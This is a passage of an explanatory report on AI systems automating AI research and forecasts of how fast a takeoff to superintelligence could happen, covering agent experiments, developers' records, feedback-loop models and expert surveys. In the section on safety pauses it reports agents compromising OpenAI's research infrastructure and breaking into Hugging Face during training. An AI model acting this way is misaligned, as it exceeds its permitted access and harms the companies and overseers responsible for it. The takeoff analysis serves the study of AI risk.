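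The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all six within 14 hours after small tests on artificial data, and spent the remaining days arguing that no such alarm could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "a huge leap".

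Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and the system's built-in review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents had time and money left, so faster agents would only have produced the same weak papers sooner. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and got another weak paper with no new contribution. This time the agent found real data to work with, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly before it had scaled up a promising idea.

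Two research questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The original authors had also worked for months and used far more computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number, and that the agents left resources unused. They disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway superintelligence unlikely. They could not test Fable 5 fairly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The result is strong evidence about two models from mid-2026 but much weaker evidence about their successors.

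The potential speedup also depends on how much AI progress requires open-ended research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that excel at scored tasks could speed up most of the work despite their poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

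This weakness could disappear quickly if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use their verdicts as a score to train agents by reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in this experiment raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they saw only bad papers, so they may reject good papers too.

### Small models and single rounds

None of these tests uses the agents' research to improve the agents themselves. When Opus 4.8 speeds up the training of NanoGPT, Opus 4.8 does not improve, so the same agent does the next round of research. A test could show that agents can produce a year's worth of improvements in a week, but not whether progress would be faster in the second week.

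Some experimenters have let agents improve their own scaffolding. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps agents according to their scores on programming tests, though parts of the search process stay fixed. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar after their own pilot runs failed, giving Fable 5 the logs and asking it to improve the agents' software. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, a mistake the research agents had also made, and did not fix the underlying problems.

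The models that agents worked on were also tiny. NanoGPT has 124 million adjustable numbers, and the largest models in PostTrainBench have about four billion. Discoveries made on small models sometimes carry over to large ones. Muon, an optimiser that a contributor invented for the speedrun, later helped to train large models such as Kimi K2. But METR points out that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know whether a new pretraining method works at full size. An agent that finds 100 promising methods in a week would still need a way to choose which to try at that size.

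### Varying labour and compute separately

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because estimates of r from historical data are too uncertain to show whether automated research would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised test that would vary labour and compute separately.

AI agents would make such an experiment cheaper. Researchers could run the speedrun with ten times as many agents on the same chips, and then with the same agents on ten times as many chips. If the extra agents achieved nothing without extra chips, that would support the view that compute limits a software intelligence explosion. If they achieved nearly as much without the extra chips as with them, that would be evidence against this view, at least for small models.

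None of the tests described here measured the effects of labour and compute separately. Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, which changes both together. While developing its test, METR moved its agents from eight chips to 32 and noticed that they spent money on thinking at about twice the rate and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments, but it reports this only as an informal impression. One of the speedrun's human contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but he was working on a model that trains in minutes, and the dispute is about models that take months.

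Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r would also require data on how companies divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Much of that information exists only inside the companies.

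## What AI developers' own records show

Some of that information became public in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to report how much of their research is done by AI. These reports are the most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own progress. But the companies chose what to measure and measured it themselves, and both have an interest in how fast their models appear to be improving.

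### Who writes the code and who leads the work

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The percentage counts lines and is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and the rest includes lines that other software generated automatically. Company leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code.

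In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code, but by the middle of 2026 they thought it was about as good.

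In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to March, but either way nearly all of the rise happened within about half a year.

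According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's post adds that it used its models to make the ratings. The scale has a sharp boundary between AL3 and AL4, so a modest improvement could push many tasks across it at about the same time. A rise from 1% to 26% therefore needn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The ratings also describe how people and AI divided the work, not how long it took.

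In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any given moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is about a fortieth of the 1.2 million copies that OpenAI's chips could in theory run at once.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, chose between each proposal and the researcher's own next step. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% the following April. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

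### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

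At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. This comparison uses the agents' running time, and an agent can take much more or less time than a person to do the same task.

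Over half of the agents' successful runs on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text they produced. An agent that needs a person to step in once per task can still save that person most of a day, but it can't run a research loop unattended overnight, let alone for four weeks.

Agents appear to have removed some obstacles for researchers. Researchers post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown significantly. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

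### More work, but less than twice the speed

The research speedup described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much smaller than the code figures might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

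If Claude writes 80% of the code, the effect on speed could be almost anything. If engineers wrote as many lines as before and Claude added four for each of theirs, output would be five times as high. If Claude instead wrote four of every five lines that the engineers would otherwise have written, output would stay the same, though the engineers would have more time for other things.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to it for four years, so the fixes didn't bring the company's next model four years closer.

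Work also piles up wherever people remain involved. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck, and that its staff had far more new ideas than they could pursue. Amdahl's law gives a sense of the effect. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads takes a tenth as long as it used to, the 64% on which it collaborates takes two-thirds as long, and the remaining 10% takes as long as ever. The total is then

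0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1 = 0.553

of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. The times are invented, but they show that Claude could be involved in 90% of the work without doubling the pace.

Computing power limits the gain as well. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. If labour and experiments contribute equally to progress, and each can partly replace the other, quadrupling labour alone only doubles the pace. It could therefore be roughly right both that each researcher gains fourfold and that the company gains less than twofold.

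Outsiders have little basis for checking what developers report. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests.

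### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. If 1% more rain brings 2% more grass, and 1% more grass brings 0.5% more sheep, the elasticity of sheep to rain is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The strength of a feedback loop is likewise the product of the elasticities around it.

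In AI research, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown about threefold a year. The return is therefore 1.

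For the last term, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use the estimate that 2.7 times as much training compute adds 6.5 points. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as the same gain in compute.

They have almost no evidence for the middle term, the extra research effort that each additional point of capability brings. So they calculate how large it would have to be:

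1 × (effort per point) × 6.5 > 1, so effort per point > 0.15.

Each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least that much.

At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Researchers have achieved that each year by tripling their effort, so each new point has required roughly 15% more effort than the last. Until now, companies have supplied the increase by hiring people and buying chips. Acceleration would reach the threshold and sustain itself if each new point raised effort by that 15% without more people or chips.

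### Where the 9% comes from

To estimate how much research effort a point has actually brought, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped software engineers at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the help from AI rose from nothing to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll, each point multiplied productivity by

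4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

which is an increase of 9%. That is below 15%, so by this estimate AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so each gain in software supplies a little over half of the extra research effort needed for the next gain of the same size. That effort produces a smaller gain, which supplies effort for a still smaller one, and the series 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to about 2.3. If these values stayed constant, software would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in staff and chips alone. Reaching that pace would take much longer than four weeks, and fitting a year of progress into four weeks would require a 13-fold speed-up.

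The 9% is probably too high as an average. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would lower the figure to between 2% and 4% per point. Anthropic's poll also covered people's own output, which is only one of the inputs to research, and it was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to a different model, Opus 4.8.

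However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI had made researchers only 1.5 times as productive by the eleventh point, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last five. Each of those five points would then have raised productivity by about 22%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

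The 15% is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving and how many index points a given improvement adds, and published estimates of both differ widely. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year. Its last column uses the lower value implied when Ho and colleagues separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if a 2.7-fold gain adds 6.5 points | Threshold if it adds 4 points |
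|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 25% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 12% |

Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold when he includes improvements made after pretraining. Combined with 6.5 points, that puts the threshold at 7%, and the 9% estimate would then mean that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. With Ho and colleagues' own values, sixfold and four points, the threshold returns to 15%.

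Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI didn't give the starting figure. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency still only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 22%.

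Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without asking people to judge their own productivity. They multiply the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI by a measure of how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. At 0.3, a company would meet the 15% threshold once running AI took up about half of its research budget. At 0.15, it would fall just short even if it spent the entire budget on running AI. Companies haven't published the budget share, so outsiders can't finish the calculation.

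Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily put a company within weeks of superhuman AI, because it determines whether progress speeds up, not how quickly.

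### Has AI progress started to speed itself up?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September 2026 essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei also called for regulation and a broader slowdown. The technology writer Ramez Naam took the opposite view the same month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

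They may disagree less than it seems, because people define "recursive self-improvement" differently. METR notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people at all. Anthropic's and OpenAI's records leave little doubt that feedback exists, but they contain no example of AI research done without people.

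The best evidence for Naam's side is that the top score on the Epoch index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, while AI went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. The rise did speed up earlier, but Epoch AI dates that change to April 2024, ten months before Claude Code existed, so coding agents can't have caused it.

AI could still have made a large contribution even though the trend is a straight line. If improvements get harder to find, steady progress requires more research effort every year. AI may have supplied part of that increase, and progress might have slowed without it. But the trend rules out a large acceleration, at least in models released by September 2026.

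### El Louadi's case against an intelligence explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further than Naam and argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion lacks empirical support. El Louadi writes that sixty years after Good proposed it, there are "exactly zero instances" on record. Self-improvement experiments produce modest gains that level off after a cycle or two. People devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. Progress has followed smooth trends, and each further gain has required more resources.

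His observation that self-improvement levels off has held up well. Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun were still slowing down in 2026, and none of Anthropic's research is fully autonomous. AI systems have taken over more of the process since he wrote, including the design of experiments in one AI safety project, but no model is known to have invented anything as important as the Transformer.

The claim that progress has been steady has held up less well, because Epoch AI found an acceleration in April 2024. But people were still doing nearly all of the research at the time, so the acceleration is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

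El Louadi's evidence on rising costs was weak from the start. He compares yearly spending, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were close to full marks by then, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models were improving.

Costs probably rose, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in modeling research effort as tripling each year. The growth models predict rising costs as long as people do most of the research, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. Rising costs therefore don't refute an explosion, as El Louadi claims they do on the grounds that it should make each improvement cheaper. The long absence of an explosion is also weak evidence against one, because no AI system did much AI research until 2025, so Good's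 argument had not really been tested.

### Pauses for safety and security

The companies' records also show pauses in training for safety or security reasons, a source of delay that the growth models leave out. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its August post on improving alignment and security.

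In a four-week takeoff, a two-week pause would take up half the time. Both companies paused over models that were far from superhuman, and a system that improved several-fold within days would presumably give them more to check. However, a company that feared losing its lead might skip the checks.

A pause on one model also needn't stop research on others. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers made up about 85% of the drop by giving more chips to other models. During a takeoff, older models would be a poorer substitute, because the speed of the loop would depend on the newest model doing the research.

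## Surveys and forecasts of the step from human-level to superhuman AI

Developers' records cover only progress to date, so any estimate of how long a whole takeoff would take is a forecast. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2012, first by polling AI experts and later by building models and scenarios, but hardly any have asked about a takeoff lasting weeks.

### Two years or thirty

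Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first polls in 2012 and 2013, with 170 respondents. They asked respondents to suppose that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was that AI far better than every human in most professions would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

The largest poll is by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Almost all of the poll's questions were the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

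For the question on takeoff, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They estimated how likely machines are to be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60% in 2022, and 10% and 50% in 2016.

Anyone who gives a 10% chance of superhuman AI within two years of human-level AI can't give more than 10% to its arrival within four weeks. If the chance were spread evenly over the two years, the first four weeks would get about 0.4%. But the spread may be uneven, since a respondent might expect either a sudden jump or decades of slow progress. The shortest period in the question is two years, so a reader can't tell from the answers which of these a respondent expects.

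The interval also starts late, when machines already beat people at everything. By then they are well past median-human ability, so the question leaves out much of takeoff. In the survey, "vastly better" means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a large fall in running costs would be enough to end the interval.

Another question asked respondents to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent in 2022 thought there was "about an even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. In 2016, 29% called this likely or quite likely, and half called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

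A respondent could accept this argument completely and still reject a takeoff within weeks. Under the argument, progress could take five years to become ten times faster, whereas fitting even one year of AI progress into four weeks requires progress to be 13 times faster from the start.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers to these surveys. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. The two milestones sound almost identical, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Both questions asked about arrival dates rather than the length of a takeoff, but a shift even a hundredth as large, about eight months, would matter for a takeoff of weeks.

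The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, according to a correction to its *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different, because a panellist who thought rapid progress impossible could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to say it had happened.

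### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews provide more detail on why researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on compute, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder to automate.

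Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one supposed limit after another disappear. Academics said the companies' view reflected their need to impress investors, and some company researchers admitted that people who believe in automated AI research are more likely to take jobs there. One academic said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Views also differed within the companies. One company researcher compared recursive improvement to an event horizon beyond which he could see nothing, while another expected the change to be gradual.

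The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually continues without people. That definition has no time limit, and effective compute already grows exponentially, so someone could expect both an intelligence explosion and a ten-year takeoff. Field and colleagues found wide disagreement about how quickly it would happen, but did not turn these views into a forecast.

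They also don't claim that their sample is representative. They invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) accepted. They found ten of the 25 through personal connections or recommendations, and chose others for their writing on recursive improvement. This is a sensible way to collect arguments, but it can't show what share of AI researchers hold each view.

### Davidson's 2023 model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimates how long AI takeoff would take. It compares the effective compute needed to train AI that could automate all human jobs with the amount needed for AI that could automate 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson considered anything from ten times to a billion times as much possible, and around ten thousand times most likely.

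In Davidson's model, two feedback loops drive AI progress. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI systems take over some of the research into software and chips. Davidson ran the model repeatedly with random values for its many inputs, and going from 20% to 100% typically took about three years.

His estimate for the next step was much less formal. He guessed that AI as good as human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks would become far better than them within one to 12 months. His main reason was that software efficiency was doubling about once a year, and AI would increase research effort more than tenfold.

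If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, software would double every five weeks. It would improve about a thousandfold in 12 months but not quite double in one month. The short end of Davidson's range therefore requires either a speed-up much greater than tenfold or a superhuman system only slightly better than a human-level one.

A worked example in the review gives a much greater speed-up. In it, the first software doubling after human-level AI takes four million researcher-years, a hundred times as many as a doubling took in 2023. A tenth of the chips that trained the AI could run 100 million copies of it as researchers. Dividing four million by 100 million gives about two weeks, though the example gives roughly a month. Both figures assume that 100 million researchers can divide the work perfectly and never wait for an experiment.

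The full model uses more cautious assumptions, limiting how well labour can replace other inputs. Davidson's setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.67 in Whitfill and Wu's terms, below the threshold of 1. The reviewer found that the explosion disappeared if either this limit or the penalty for parallel work was severe enough, and also under the model's own "conservative" settings.

Davidson's model is now mostly of historical interest. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and he has since built the simulation with Houlden that gives a 60% chance of at least three years' progress within one year. But his earlier model changed how people argued about takeoff, because it let them disagree about particular inputs.

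### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the group thought there were no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

Its takeoff forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the work of a company's best programmers, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can replace all the human researchers as well. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice as much as that person is better than a typical colleague. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

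For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long the software research would take today's human staff without AI. They also estimated how many times faster AI would make the work at the start and end of the stage. The last column below is a rough calculation, the human time divided by the geometric mean of the two speedups.

| Stage | Time with human researchers only | Speed multiplier, start to end | Approximate time with AI |
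|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 7 weeks |

The three stages together fit 118 years of human work into about nine months. Only the last stage takes weeks, and it starts with a system that is already far better at AI research than anyone alive. To fit all three stages into four weeks, research would have to be about 1,500 times faster on average, though the system at the start makes it only five times faster. Even then, the final system would fall well short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

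The estimates for the later stages depend heavily on guesswork. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasters estimated some of the times humans would need using a value for diminishing returns that they had "crudely" derived from their own guess about the first stage. An error in the four-year estimate for that stage could therefore carry over into the estimates of decades for later stages. The forecast also held compute constant, so its predicted takeoff would be too slow if companies kept adding chips.

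Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the AI 2027 team, suggests thinking of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Most of the team expected events to move more slowly.

### Three revisions

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with a new model, in which takeoff starts with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. After that, coding matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration depends mainly on research taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find.

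With the middle value for each input, better taste alone isn't enough to sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Growing compute and better coding also speed up research, so the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the median in *AI 2027*.

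With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. His own estimates are 30% and 60%, which put the median takeoff time between one and three years. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project says its fastest simulated runs take months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.

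The next major change made very short takeoffs less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time needed to train a new AI model before a software improvement can take effect, which had previously been left out of the forecasting model.

Brendan Halstead suspected that the model was still missing other delays. He therefore made a random quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months, from an automated coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. This lowers the chance of a takeoff within weeks to three quarters of its previous value. He chose the numbers by judgement, but they show that he doubts the fastest takeoffs in his own model, even though he takes fast takeoffs seriously.

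In November the group moved in the other direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

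Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If both happen, the gap between them would be under a year. They also cite a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

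These forecasts make a takeoff lasting months more plausible, but the measured speed-up is still far below what a takeoff lasting weeks would need. The 1.7-fold effect would have to double almost three times to reach even 13-fold. The new forecasts assume this effect will grow quickly, but METR's estimate can't confirm that.

### The forecasts compared

The intervals below start and end at different points, so a shorter figure doesn't always mean a faster takeoff.

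| Forecast | Start | End | Central estimate | Chance of weeks or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | Typical human level in most professions | Far better than every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Better and cheaper than humans at every task | Vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Not asked |
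| Davidson, 2023 | Professional level at nearly all cognitive tasks | Very significantly better at nearly all of them | 1 to 12 months | Not stated |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 9 months | Not stated for the whole takeoff |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Between 1 and 3 years | Not stated, but 30% for under a year |

Only Müller and Bostrom's survey starts from AI with close to median-human ability. Most of the later forecasts start when AI can do expert work, so they leave out any time AI needs to go from median-human to expert ability.

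The surveys imply much slower takeoffs than the scenarios. This may be partly because most respondents answered before AI wrote much code, and many had probably never thought about the question. The scenario writers have thought about it for years, but people who find a fast takeoff plausible are also more likely to spend years modelling one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may similarly attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

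The scenarios also share authors and sources, so they provide fewer independent opinions than there are publications. Davidson wrote the 2023 model, worked on the 2025 simulation, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper and supplied the simple model in the November update. The AI Futures Project relied on METR's time horizons for its early forecasts and on METR's report for its latest one. Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also cited METR. Burtsev, whose scenarios aren't forecasts, used the AI Impacts and LEAP surveys to set their starting pace. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is wrong, several of these forecasts will be wrong too.

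### The record so far

Nobody can check forecasts of how long a takeoff would last, because none has happened. The only forecasts with a track record are those about the progress leading up to it, and they have often been wrong.

AI researchers have tended to expect progress later than it came. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. Agents in PostTrainBench were fine-tuning small models by early 2026. This result doesn't contradict the forecast, but it suggests that many respondents expected slower progress.

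The scenario writers have erred in both directions. After *AI 2027*, they postponed their forecast date for a superhuman coder by three to five years, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before such a coder existed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, his median was November 2027.

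In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Three months later, it calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures measure different things, because the August one combined many kinds of prediction. But Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why their model missed the acceleration. Until they do, its figures for very fast takeoffs deserve little confidence, whether high or low.

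In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should have moved towards faster progress but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can score, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary research. Naam's evidence gives good reason to doubt forecasts that treat benchmark time horizons as a measure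 of real work. But he uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR's estimate was about, so Naam and METR could each be right about the company they studied.
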